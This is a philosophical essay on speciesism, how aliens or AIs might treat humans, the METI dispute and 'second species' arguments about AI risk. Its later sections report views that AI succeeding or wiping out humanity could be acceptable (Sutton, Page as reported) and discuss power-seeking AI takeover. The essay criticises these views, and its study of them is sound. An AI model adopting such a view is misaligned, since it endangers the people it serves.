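The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who thinks we would have duties to radically enhanced humans, criticised Williams at length in 2010. Grau defends Williams against him in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016). Grau finds the moral case for vegetarianism compelling and does not want to excuse animal suffering. He defends the modest claim that being human can matter morally, and leaves open when and how much.

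Savulescu first objects that Williams exaggerates the difference between favouring humans and racism. Racists could treat race as a basic reason and offer no rationalisations, and people who favour humans could offer bad ones, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have usually worked, not claiming that they had to work that way. Williams had also conceded that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference. So Savulescu misread him on this point.

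Even so, the comparison with racism still holds. *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (Jaquet 2025) describes a white man called Buck who disrespects black people and favours white people, but has never thought about anyone's moral status. Buck is plainly a racist, and Jaquet suspects that many racists are like him. If so, racism depends less on bad justifications than Williams supposed, and in that respect is more like a simple preference for one's own kind.

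The second complaint is about Williams's view that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from motives the person already has. Savulescu thinks the badness of someone's pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whatever our motives. He objects that on Williams's view, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau answers that this overlooks how much deliberation and imagination can change what a person cares about. He adds that if some reasons don't depend on our motives, one of them might be a reason to care about humanity.

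Williams and Savulescu disagree about reasons in a way that affects whether aliens could have a reason to care about us. If Williams is right, an alien with no motive that could lead it to care about us has no reason to do so, whereas if Savulescu is right, it may have a reason to relieve our pain just as we do. But it might never act on that reason, just as a smoker may have every reason to quit and still keep smoking.

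Savulescu's third complaint, which he makes at least six times, is that species membership is arbitrary, since it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines us discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon, and says we probably wouldn't mind much. Grau agrees, but thinks this is because we would still regard them as human. The idea of a human being that matters morally is the everyday one, which people had long before they knew about genes. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and according to Grau, Patrone too thinks Williams had more than a simple biological category in mind.

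Jaquet, who thinks speciesism is wrong, takes the same view of the everyday idea. He discusses a hypothetical baby named Anomaly, born to human parents, who looks human but has such unusual DNA that she could never reproduce with a human. He predicts that most people who favour humans would insist that Anomaly is human and that they do not have the genetic definition of a species in mind. So Savulescu's complaint does not apply to the everyday idea. A further argument would be needed to show that this idea deserves the moral weight people give it.

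Savulescu and Singer both object that Williams's ideal observer cares only about suffering. They argue that an observer who also considered happiness would want to destroy the planet only if it contained more misery than joy. Grau thinks that Williams chose the simplest version because he believed his point applied to every version. Anyone who really felt all the world's suffering, he argues, would be so tormented that also feeling its pleasures would be little consolation.

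I would not call this complaint a misreading, because Williams did write that, very roughly speaking, Singer thinks only suffering ultimately matters, and Singer denies it. Grau's defence also assumes that the observer has to feel what it weighs. A transport minister can see that one road design will kill fewer people than another without experiencing each crash, and a utilitarian may want the observer only for such comparisons. Grau does mention Williams's reply in an earlier book that a more detached observer might not favour utilitarianism at all.

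Savulescu says that even if morality favoured the aliens, self-interest could justify us in resisting them. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether people who reject the human prejudice could resist on moral grounds. In the end, Savulescu seems to accept that they might not be able to. "We might have reason to save or create such vastly superior lives", he writes, instead of continuing the human line. Here the two sides understand each other but disagree. Williams thought it a serious objection to a moral theory that it might require us to help in our own removal, whereas Singer and Savulescu are prepared to accept that it might.

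### What loyalty permits

Jeff McMahan, whose doctorate Williams supervised, was too intimidated to ask why Williams saw nothing seriously wrong with killing animals. In his memoir *Bernard Williams*, McMahan recalls hoping to find the answer in the lecture and being disappointed. He accepts that relationships can give us stronger reasons to benefit some beings than others. For example, he has much more reason to protect his own child than a stranger's, but his reason not to *kill* the stranger's child is about as strong as his reason not to kill his own. So even if sharing a species is an important relationship, it might justify saving a human before an animal with similar mental abilities, but not tormenting or killing the animal.

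McMahan also thinks that sharing a species is a weak relationship, like sharing a race or nationality. People don't have a much stronger reason to help a stranger from their own country than one from abroad.

Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, says that critics including Singer and McMahan have misunderstood Williams, and she relates the lecture to his wider criticisms of moral theory. McMahan does misread the lecture when he assumes that it was meant to justify our present treatment of animals, since Williams said that opponents of speciesism "quite often have a point about particular policies toward other animals". But McMahan's distinction between helping and harming doesn't depend on what Williams was trying to justify, and Williams said little about what loyalty does not permit.

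Cora Diamond had earlier pointed out that we don't eat our dead. A corpse cannot suffer, reason or make plans, so these characteristics don't easily explain our respect for it. Grau uses her example against Savulescu's claim that what people really value in each other is the characteristics that make someone a person. The example is good evidence about what people value, but it doesn't show that they are right. McMahan asks whether such practices give us reason to doubt the theory, or the other way round.

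McMahan follows the theory far enough to say he is inclined to think we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out, which is close to the conclusion Williams thought too crazy to accept. Grau doubts that argument alone will ever settle such disagreements.

Jaquet has two further arguments against favouring humans, but only one applies to Williams. The one that doesn't is in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* (Jaquet 2024), which criticises favouring humans because of something associated with being human, such as intelligence. Jaquet argues that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that feature, so if intelligence is what matters, we should favour intelligent beings of any species. Williams could agree, because he appealed to humanity directly. But the argument weakens the hope that aliens will spare us because we are intelligent, since aliens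 who valued intelligence and had more of it than us would have more reason to favour themselves.

Jaquet's other argument, in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, is a debunking one of the kind Kahane analysed. Jaquet claims that people believe human interests matter much more than those of animals largely because they eat meat. Most meat-eaters think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, and believing that humans matter more makes them feel better about eating meat. Hopster finds this interesting but says it is hard to tell how much of the belief comes from this source. Eating meat also seems unlikely to explain Williams's main example, since vegetarians presumably rescue people from burning buildings too.

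### What the loyalty means for aliens and AIs

If Williams is right, humans may favour humans without believing that humans have any special place in the universe. This doesn't help someone who expects aliens or AIs to favour us, as the following argument shows:

1. Humans may give humans extra weight because humans are their own kind.
2. Nothing in this reason depends on which kind it is.
3. So other beings capable of such loyalty may give extra weight to *their* own kind.

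*Slandering Speciesism*, a defence of favouring humans, describes the bond between humans as indexical. An indexical word, such as "here", refers to different things depending on who uses it, so "one of us" refers to humans when a human says it and to Martians when a Martian does. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1983 that members of any species may perhaps give extra weight to their own kind, and that simply being human might command special respect only from other humans. Williams's story also depends on this symmetry. He thought we have never needed to spell out our loyalty to humans only because we have never met anyone with the same kind of loyalty to another species.

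Our loyalty to humanity therefore gives an alien no reason to treat us well. A Leeds United fan can't expect Manchester United fans to support Leeds. He can at most expect them to understand his loyalty, since they have a team of their own.

The symmetry does not leave aliens free to do whatever they like to us. If McMahan is right that a close relationship strengthens our reasons to help but hardly affects our reasons not to harm, the same should be true for aliens. An alien doctor may treat injured aliens first, but may not cut up humans for spare parts. *Slandering Speciesism* also holds that if some members of a species could make agreements with us, we would have to recognise all its members as moral equals. Visitors who reasoned in this way would owe us the same. But a mind far beyond ours might not count us as capable of making agreements, just as we don't make contracts with dogs.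 These arguments are also about what aliens *ought* to do, so they protect us only if the aliens care about that.

An AI might be an exception if its developers managed to make it loyal to humans. Otherwise, anyone who hopes that aliens or AIs will treat us well needs another reason for that hope, such as their concern for everyone who can suffer. Williams's managerial aliens had something like that concern, but humanity still wasn't safe from them.

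### Whether machines should replace us

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once had a version of the argument between the collaborators and the resisters. According to the New York Times, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. Page still insisted that people should pursue his utopia, and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life-forms.

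Musk gave his own version in court in 2026, when he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports his testimony that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk claimed that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. He was testifying about a rival to support his own lawsuit. In the New York Times account, Page dismisses Musk's warning and stands by his utopia, but does not say that human extinction would be fine. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected the lawsuit in May, but the case was about OpenAI's change of direction and did not settle what Page had said.

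Whatever Page's exact words, it isn't obvious that Musk was speciesist in Singer's sense. Singer thinks that a being has interests if it can suffer or enjoy life. If an AI can do neither, a person who puts humans first isn't neglecting its interests, because it has none. If it can do either, its interests should count, but so should everyone else's. Equal consideration therefore doesn't justify dismissing the deaths of billions of people because some AIs would survive. Someone who held the view that Musk attributes to Page would be favouring one kind of mind over another, which is what the word "speciesist" was meant to criticise.

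The AI researcher Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has more openly defended AIs succeeding humans. He asked an audience to imagine that AIs take over and kill us all, and to consider whether that would be so bad. He said that humans succeeded earlier forms of life and that it is "kind of arrogant" to think our form should last for ever.

This treats two different claims as one. Someone can accept that humans will not last for ever, and even that something better may follow them, without accepting that it would be all right for the successors to kill them. An old man may be glad that his children will inherit his house, but it isn't arrogant of him to object if they try to kill him.

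Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence, answer this kind of argument in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they do care about other minds, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They would hate to see humans create machines that think and feel and then enslave them. They also want humanity to build superintelligence one day, but only after people understand the technology much better.

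They oppose replacement for two kinds of reason. First, wiping out humanity would be a terrible wrong in itself, however good the future that followed. Second, the future would probably not be good, because a superintelligence might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares illustrates this danger with a parable about an AI that stages endless puppet shows for nobody. The AI is a disaster for aliens as well as humans, because it tears apart the stars of young alien civilisations and burns their children along with ours.

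Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that people who respect all kinds of values should respect an AI's values too. They reply that most possible minds would not return that respect. They compare the problem to the paradox of tolerance, in which a tolerant society may not survive if it tolerates those who would destroy it. They would let a diverse civilisation include a few minds with no interest in variety or feeling, given suitable safeguards, but they don't want such a mind to have absolute power over everyone else. They add that people could hold off for now and look for a saner approach, so they don't have to choose between rushing ahead and keeping the universe for humans for ever.

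Sutton could reject the second reason, because it depends on a prediction about minds that nobody has built. If he were confident that our successors would be conscious, happy and kind to one another, the disagreement with him about the future would be mostly about facts. The first reason seems harder for him to answer, because the wrong done to the people who die doesn't depend on how well their killers live afterwards.

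Yudkowsky and Soares are resisters, but their reasons are that killing is bad and that minds in general have value, both of which an alien could accept. Williams appeals instead to loyalty to the species, which would support resistance even if the newcomers were better than us. In that case, Yudkowsky and Soares could no longer say that the future would be a wasteland, but they could still object to the killing. They might welcome Williams's aliens as neighbours and learn a lot from them about running a peaceful society, but they would not agree to die for the sake of a better universe.

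## Expecting kindly aliens: the dispute over sending messages to space

Williams invented his aliens to test a moral argument, but some people have tried to contact real ones. Most researchers in the *search for extraterrestrial intelligence*, or SETI, only listen for signals. *Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence*, or METI, means sending signals in the hope that aliens will hear them. Whether this is a good idea depends heavily on how the aliens would treat us, so people who argue about METI have to say what they expect of them and why.

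### From Arecibo to the protocol of 2026

In 1974 the Arecibo radio observatory in Puerto Rico sent 1,679 bits of data towards a cluster of stars about 25,000 light years away. Arranged correctly, the bits form a picture that includes a human figure, the shape of DNA and the layout of the solar system. A reply could not reach us for about 50,000 years, and the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf, in Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* (2022), calls the transmission "a bit of a throwaway stunt". In 1962 Soviet scientists had bounced the Morse code for "Mir", "Lenin" and "USSR" off Venus, and that signal is still travelling towards a star about 2,100 light years away.

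*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) reports that the Nobel laureate astronomer Martin Ryle opposed sending messages to space because he feared that aliens would attack us.

Carl Sagan and the radio astronomer Frank Drake were more hopeful. Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* credits them with the greetings carried by the Pioneer and Voyager spacecraft. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (Haqq-Misra, 2018) says Sagan imagined a long conversation in which aliens would pass on advanced knowledge. But he also saw dangers. In a book with the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, he suggested that aliens might want humans for some talent we don't know we have, much as we keep sea lions partly because they can balance a ball on their noses.

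The science-fiction writer David Brin, one of the sharpest critics of sending messages to space, complained in 2009 that supporters of SETI took for granted that any advanced civilisation would help others and expect nothing back. Brin thought this reflected the values of a few modern Westerners. He pointed out that animals make sacrifices mostly for their relatives, and cooperate with others mostly when they get something in return. He noted that people now try to save stranded whales, though for most of history they would have taken the meat, and he credited the change to education and having enough to eat. He also asked what moral systems lions or solitary tigers would have produced if they had become intelligent instead of us.

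Brin's argument is a charge of anthropocentrism, since he suspected that our admiration for altruism is a quirk of sociable apes. He thought aliens would be more likely to understand a fair exchange than a gift, though he did not conclude that they would be hostile. He warned against broadcasting our music and art for nothing, because they may be all we have to trade.

In 2010 Stephen Hawking warned more bluntly that announcing ourselves might invite a roaming species to strip the Earth of its resources. Scharf doubts that anyone would travel between stars for water or metal, which are common in space. But a habitable planet, or the products of billions of years of evolution, might be worth the trip.

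Some critics have called for a worldwide moratorium on transmitting. Supporters of METI answer that it is too late to hide, since advanced aliens should already have noticed our broadcasts, our city lights or the composition of our atmosphere. The psychologist Douglas Vakoch, a leading advocate of METI, adds that the younger civilisation may have to transmit first. He argues that older ones may have stopped using radio in ways that we could overhear, so there will be nothing to hear if everyone only listens.

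The claim that it is too late to hide depends on disputed facts. Baum and his colleagues thought that aliens within 50 light years could watch our television programmes. Brin replied to such claims that ordinary broadcasts fade into noise after about one light year, whereas deliberate transmissions are far brighter. How far away our broadcasts can be detected depends partly on the size of the aliens' antenna. Even if aliens have noticed us, the fact that they haven't harmed us yet doesn't show that they mean no harm. We have been leaking radio signals for only about a century, so even a response at the speed of light could have reached us only from within about 50 light years.

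The formal rules mostly concern what to do after a detection. The International Academy of Astronautics adopted a voluntary declaration in 1989 about how scientists should check and announce evidence of aliens, and shortened it in 2010. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) describe a new revision in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*. They invited more than 350 people to comment on one draft and received 30 responses, most favourable. Under the September 2025 draft, scientists who confirm a detection should not reply until international consultations, held through the United Nations and similar bodies, have considered whether to answer and what to say. The Academy (2026) announced in June that it had ratified the update. IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'UFO Files' Spark Action as 1,000 Scientists Issue Strict Warning* (2026) quotes the same restriction from the final text.

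Under the 2025 draft, astronomers who detect aliens should wait for international consultation before replying, but a footnote exempted messages sent before any detection. This leaves the main dispute unresolved, because Brin and Hawking were worried about humans sending the first message.

### The survival argument

The hope for kindly aliens is also common outside astronomy. Paul Gilster used to ask lay audiences what they thought would happen if we met aliens. In *SETI and Altruism* (2020), published on his website Centauri Dreams, he recalls that people usually expected something like a new Renaissance, with aliens as the teachers. When he asked why they watched films about alien invasions, they said the films were fun.

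One argument for this hope has persisted for decades. The physicist Jonathan Jiang and his colleagues used it in 2022, when they proposed an updated version of the Arecibo message. It goes like this:

1. A civilisation that has powerful technology and remains aggressive will probably destroy itself.
2. So a civilisation that has had such technology for a long time is probably not aggressive.
3. Any aliens we contact will probably have had it for a long time.
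4. So any aliens we contact will probably treat us peacefully.

The third step is the most secure. Humans have had radio for about a century, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age, so it would be a strange coincidence if another civilisation had reached the same point at the same time. A civilisation much less advanced than ours couldn't communicate with us.

The first step generalises from humans alone, and our outcome is still unknown. We have had nuclear weapons since 1945 and have not destroyed ourselves. A civilisation could also stop fighting without becoming kind. One side may win and rule everyone else, and the science writer Keith Cooper, in his conversation with Gilster, imagines a planet at peace under a dictatorship. A civilisation that had settled many planets, the kind that could reach us, would also be hard to destroy in one war, however quarrelsome it was.

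Even if we accept the first three steps, they show at most that old civilisations have stopped fighting among themselves. The conclusion doesn't follow, because it is about how those civilisations treat outsiders. Cooper points out that a xenophobic civilisation could be at peace with its own members and malevolent towards life elsewhere.

Survival might require restraint towards outsiders if the outsiders could hit back. Baum and his colleagues raise this possibility when they call noncooperation a risky strategy that may shorten a civilisation's life. But if the aliens are far older than we are, they are probably also far stronger, and hurting us would carry little risk. So step 3 makes it more likely that the aliens have outgrown war with one another, but it also removes their main practical reason to be careful with us. They might still fear punishment by a third party, in which case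 our safety would depend on the norms of other advanced civilisations.

Baum and his colleagues give a better argument from survival, based on consumption. Some have suggested that we see no galactic empires because civilisations that grow exponentially use up their resources and collapse. If so, the civilisations that remain should be those that learned to live within their means, and they would have less need to take our resources. This is a reason to expect a lower risk of plunder, but not to expect affection. A society may look after a forest because it values the forest or because it will want timber next year, and only the first motive would extend to a forest it had no use for. Baum and his colleagues also admit that a civilisation could expand as fast as it sustainably can. Such a civilisation would probably consume the Earth, and would destroy us if we got in its way.

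Gilster calls the survival argument anthropocentric, given that we know of no life beyond Earth. He is right that it treats the danger that frightened humans most in the twentieth century as a test every civilisation must pass. But it doesn't assume that humans have special importance, because if it were sound, any species the aliens met could expect to be treated well.

Pessimists also generalize from humans to aliens. James Trefil and Michael Summers, in a book that Gilster quotes, argue that natural selection favors competition, and that more than twenty other hominid species have disappeared. They conclude that aliens will probably be no gentler than we are. Cooper replies that humans are a sample of one, and that on a harsh planet the survivors might be those who cooperate. He also asks whether evolved habits would still matter in beings that were no longer biological. These replies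 weaken the pessimists' prediction, but they don't give us reason to expect aliens to be gentler.

### How contact could help or harm us

Baum and his colleagues thought most writers on contact considered only the one or two scenarios that matched their own hopes and fears, so they listed as many as they could and sorted them by their effect on humans.

| Effect on humans | How it could happen | Attitude of the aliens |
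|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | We detect them and learn that we are not alone | Any |
| Beneficial | They teach us science or help us avoid a catastrophe | Cooperative |
| Beneficial | They attack and lose, and we study their technology | Hostile |
| Neutral | They hide, live too far away or escape our notice | Any |
| Neutral | They bore us, or need help that offsets the benefit of meeting them | Indifferent or friendly |
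| Harmful | They eat, enslave or attack us for their own benefit | Selfish |
| Harmful | They harm us because they think it best for everyone | Universalist |
| Harmful | They bring a disease, an invasive species or a computer virus by accident | Any |

Harmful scenarios take up much of their analysis, but the authors warn that this doesn't make harm more likely, and they don't estimate any probabilities. The list is more useful for showing how loosely the outcome depends on the aliens' attitude. We could benefit from hostile aliens, as in *The War of the Worlds*, where microbes kill the invading Martians, and friendly visitors could kill us with a disease.

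The authors distinguish selfish aliens from universalist ones by what they value for its own sake. Selfish aliens value only their own lives, happiness or other goods. Universalist aliens value the same things equally wherever they occur, so if they value happiness, they value ours as much as their own. The authors regard a human ethics that values only human things for their own sake as selfish on the scale of a civilisation.

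A universalist might destroy us even if it had no bias against us. Suppose it wants there to be as many living beings as possible. If it could use the Earth's matter and energy to support more lives than the planet does now, it would have a reason to replace us, even after counting our lives fully. The paper compares this to Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which aliens demolish the Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass.

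Other universalists might value civilisations. They would prefer ours to survive if nothing else were at stake, but they might see how quickly we are expanding and decide that we will one day destroy others. They might then strike early, since a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. The changing chemistry of our atmosphere could alert them to our expansion, so the paper suggests leaving evidence of environmental damage out of our messages. It also suggests not denying the damage, in case the aliens already know about it and catch us lying.

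They support the possibility of harmful universalism with a human example. Some people who value ecosystems for their own sake have argued that the Earth would be better off with far fewer humans, or none. Since humans can reach this conclusion about their own species, aliens could too.

This danger comes from combining equal concern with the aim of producing the largest total good. A doctor may care equally about all her patients and still refuse to kill one for organs that would save five others. Universalist aliens with a similar rule against killing would be much less dangerous to us. So we need to know both whom the aliens care about and what they would refuse to do for the greater good.

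The accidental harms bear more directly on messages. Baum and his colleagues think an alien disease might be devastating because our bodies would have no defence against it, or harmless because it had evolved to infect something else. They advise against broadcasting details of our biology because malicious aliens could use them to design a weapon. The Arecibo message had already included the shape of DNA. In 1983, two Japanese astronomers sent pictures of DNA's structure and the formulae of its components towards the star Altair. Altair is 16.7 light years away, so a reply could have arrived as early as 2017.

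### A rule for deciding whether to transmit

Haqq-Misra, one of the authors of the 2011 analysis, later used a formula to show what people disagree about when they argue over METI:

*U*<sub>M</sub> = *p*<sub>d</sub>⟨*M*⟩ − *C*

- *U*<sub>M</sub> is the overall value of transmitting.
- *p*<sub>d</sub> is the probability that aliens detect the transmission.
- ⟨*M*⟩ is the expected value to humans of the aliens' response. The angle brackets mean an average over the possible responses, weighted by how likely each one is. It is positive if the response is good for us on average, and negative if it is bad.
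- *C* is the financial cost of transmitting.

Under this rule, a transmission is worth sending if *U*<sub>M</sub> is above zero. In an invented example, a transmission costs £1 million and has a one in 10,000 chance of detection. An optimist who thinks the response would on average be worth £1 trillion to humanity expects a benefit of £100 million. Subtracting the cost leaves £99 million, so the optimist transmits. For a pessimist who thinks the response would on average cost humanity £1 trillion, *U*<sub>M</sub> is minus £101 million. Someone who sets ⟨*M*⟩ at zero gets minus £1 million, the cost of the transmission.

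Haqq-Misra names each of these assumptions. Under *precautionary malevolence*, ⟨*M*⟩ is negative, so we should not transmit. Under *assumed benevolence*, it is zero or more, but a transmission is justified only if its benefit exceeds its cost. In the invented example, the average response would have to be worth more than £10 billion. Under *preliminary neutrality*, ⟨*M*⟩ is zero, so governments have no reason to pay for METI, but enthusiasts may spend their own money. Haqq-Misra adds that if anyone finds aliens, the neutral policy would be to stop transmitting at once and hold a global discussion.

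The formula also shows why it isn't enough to think that aliens are probably kind. Suppose that in the same example there is a 99% chance of a response worth £1 trillion and a 1% chance of one that costs us £200 trillion. The average is about minus £1 trillion, so the rule is against transmitting. Similarly, someone can be fairly sure that a mushroom is edible and be right not to eat it. Putting a price on human extinction is also somewhat artificial, and a person who refuses to do so will find the rule hard to use.

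Haqq-Misra claims to prove that only the discovery of aliens could tell us whether ⟨*M*⟩ is positive or negative. He relies on Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. He shows how to turn the question about aliens into a question about whether a certain program stops, and concludes that it can't be answered in advance. This doesn't follow, because we can tell whether some programs will stop. For example, a program that stops only if 91 is a prime number will never stop, because 91 is 7 times 13. To prove his claim, Haqq-Misra would have to show the reverse, that a method for answering the question about aliens would also solve Turing's problem.

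His conclusion is plausible without the proof, since nobody can observe aliens' behavior until we find some. He uses it to argue against a moratorium on sending messages until we know more, which he points out would last until SETI succeeded. But evidence can change a probability without settling the matter. If astronomers surveyed millions of planets and found that something unnatural had burnt several to cinders, we would have learned a good deal about ⟨*M*⟩ without meeting any aliens.

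### Zoos and dark forests

Some explanations of why we have heard nothing from aliens also predict how they would treat us. One explanation is that there is nobody within reach. Another, the *zoo hypothesis*, is that aliens know about us but hide, treating the Earth like a wildlife reserve. They might watch from the asteroid belt or, if they were very advanced, surround us with a planetarium that shows an empty universe. They might reveal themselves once we achieved international unity, for example, or sent enough messages of our own.

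This idea fairly plainly reflects human habits. People set up nature reserves and watch birds from hides, and some regret what their ancestors did to less powerful societies. The proposed entry requirements also look like things that people who write about space already admire. Aliens might not care whether Earth's nations get on.

The hypothesis also gives humans a modest special place. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, point out that it assumes aliens can see something in us that sets us apart from other animals. It also requires every alien to keep the secret. The astronomer Jason Wright calls it a "monocultural fallacy" to assume that a whole alien civilisation would decide and act as one. A single alien could reveal the secret by contacting us, much as a few people with a radio telescope have sent messages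 on behalf of all humans.

We would hear nothing whether aliens were keeping us in a zoo or didn't exist, so we can't tell from the silence which is true. Being in a zoo wouldn't guarantee kind treatment either. The keepers might help us one day, but they might also kill some of us, as wardens who protect a reserve sometimes shoot some of its deer.

According to the *dark forest hypothesis*, named after a novel in Liu Cixin's trilogy *The Three-Body Problem*, we have not heard from aliens because they are afraid to reveal themselves. The hypothesis assumes that every civilisation wants to survive and keeps expanding in a galaxy with limited room. Because no signal travels faster than light, everything one civilisation knows about another is out of date, and a harmless neighbour may have become dangerous by the time anyone hears of it. So the safest policy is to keep quiet and destroy any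 civilisation you discover before it can do the same to you.

This resembles a familiar human situation, in which two frightened armies each consider striking first. Szocik and Abylkasymova compare it to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people without a government fear and attack one another. The hypothesis doesn't attribute hatred or cruelty to aliens, so it is harder to dismiss than a film about monsters. But it may project onto them the human habit of assuming the worst about a rival and acting on that assumption. It also takes constant expansion for granted, though aliens who had learned to live on the resources they had might not expand at all.

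Liu's reasoning about light also counts against striking first. If you detect a signal from 500 light years away, it left 500 years ago, and your weapon will take at least another 500 years to arrive. By then the civilisation will have had at least a thousand years to arm itself and settle other planets. Any survivors will have a strong reason to look for you. Striking first is attractive only if you can be confident of killing everyone, and the delay that creates the fear also makes it hard to be that confident.

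The Earth's survival is weak evidence that the neighbourhood is safe, even though its atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. As in Carter's argument about our own existence, nobody would be left to ask the question on a planet that hunters had destroyed.

### Aliens who do not notice us

Szocik and Abylkasymova question an assumption that the zoo and dark forest hypotheses share, that aliens would see us as intelligent. They ask us to imagine that aliens regard us roughly as we regard fish. We know that fish do things, but we don't think of them as intelligent in the way we are. Aliens may likewise see that we are alive but miss our intelligence, even if they are much cleverer than us.

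They support this by arguing that our intelligence evolved to make up for our lack of claws, armour and great speed. If alien bodies solved the same problems in other ways, alien intelligence might serve quite different purposes, and aliens might not recognise our cities, equations and radio signals as the work of intelligent beings. In that case the Arecibo message would convey nothing, since its designers relied on numbers and chemistry to show that somebody had sent it.

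Szocik and Abylkasymova think the main benefit to us is that such aliens would have no reason to fear us as rivals, and so would lack the motive for a dark forest attack. The aliens might also protect us as living things, just as our space agencies try not to contaminate places that may have traces of life. But Szocik and Abylkasymova also describe bad outcomes. The aliens might kill people when landing a spacecraft, noticing them no more than we notice insects on a road. Or they might destroy all life they found, in case it one day evolved into a threat.

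This last possibility contradicts the paper's earlier statement that such aliens would never harm us intentionally. That statement assumed that nothing on Earth would attract or threaten them, which is a further claim about their interests. They could harm us intentionally without considering whether we are intelligent, just as a farmer may trap moles without ever wondering whether moles are.

The authors conclude that we should do everything we can to avoid detection, since aliens of this kind might harm us without meaning to. But by the authors' own account, these aliens would not recognise a radio message as a message, so a ban on METI would do little to hide us. They could still detect life on Earth from the oxygen in the air, which we would have to remove or disguise to escape their notice.

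## How humans treat weaker animals

Humans have overwhelming power over almost every other large animal on Earth. Several writers use our treatment of those animals to predict how a stronger mind would treat us, since nobody has observed an alien civilisation dealing with a weaker species.

### Chimpanzees, gorillas and pigs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the quickest way to explain the danger of AI is the "second species" argument. Its premise is that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. Its conclusion is "That's scary." He sometimes shortens the argument to the advice that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

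Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses the argument that humans control what happens to chimpanzees because of our intelligence rather than our strength, so we should be careful about building anything more intelligent than ourselves. He calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. A human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many places, so our power may come as much from accumulated culture as from clever brains. He thinks the most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AIs, which gives us less to fear from them.

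The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar argument, which he calls the "gorilla problem". Campanella (2024) explains that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the lineage that became human, which went on to marginalise gorillas. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell says that other species survive "only because we deign to allow it". He is answering the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless because there are many kinds of intelligence. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably remember sequences of digits better than we do, but this hasn't helped them. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), he said nobody had offered a plausible story about how a less intelligent species could control more intelligent machines for ever.

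Carlsmith and Russell are arguing about who would be in control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes further and predicts how the powerful would behave. In a passage that Quotewise, a quotation site, reproduces, he advises anyone curious about how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people to look at how people treat animals. He admits the analogy isn't perfect but calls it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine". His prediction can be put like this:

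1. Humans are the only beings we have observed with overwhelming power over others.
2. Humans have used that power in ways that are very bad for many of those others.
3. A superintelligence would have similar power over humans.
4. So, absent other information, we should expect it to treat many of us very badly.

This argument assumes that humans are typical of powerful beings rather than special, which is the principle of mediocrity again. It also has that principle's weakness of generalising from one case.

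A reviewer of Harari's *Homo Deus* (2016) complained in Spiked that Harari projects present failings into the future because he is an "evangelical vegan", and doesn't explain why our successors would repeat them. Harari's diet is irrelevant, but it is fair to ask why they would. In the passage the reviewer quotes, though, Harari asks a moral question. If an AI should never kill humans for its own purposes, however clever it is, why may humans kill pigs? Someone who has no good answer may be inconsistent, but that is not evidence of what an AI will do.

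### Use, side effects and hostility

A powerful species can harm a weaker one by using it, as a side effect of doing something else, or because it wants to.

Most of the animals that people kill on purpose are killed for food or other uses. According to the Food and Agriculture Organization, people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, about ten for every person. Roughly nine in ten are chickens. The figure excludes fish, of which people probably kill a trillion or more a year.

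How humans treat animals has changed which animals exist. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) estimates that all wild mammals together weigh about 60 million tonnes, two thirds of it in the sea. Humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and domesticated mammals about 630 million. Wild mammals make up about 6% of total mammal weight, or 2% counting only those on land. Domestic pigs alone weigh about twice as much as all wild land mammals.

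Most of the damage humans do to species is a side effect of other activities. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services reported in 2019 that humans had driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since the sixteenth century. Hunters wiped out some, such as the great auk, for meat or feathers. But farmers also cleared forests without any interest in what lived there, and ships carried rats and cats to islands whose birds had no defence against them. In *Homo Deus*, a 2017 Carnegie Council talk, Harari said that humans destabilised the ecological system "largely due to ignorance". Ignorance may explain the spread of rats, but it can't explain all of the damage, because people have known for decades what clearing a rainforest does and have continued to do it.

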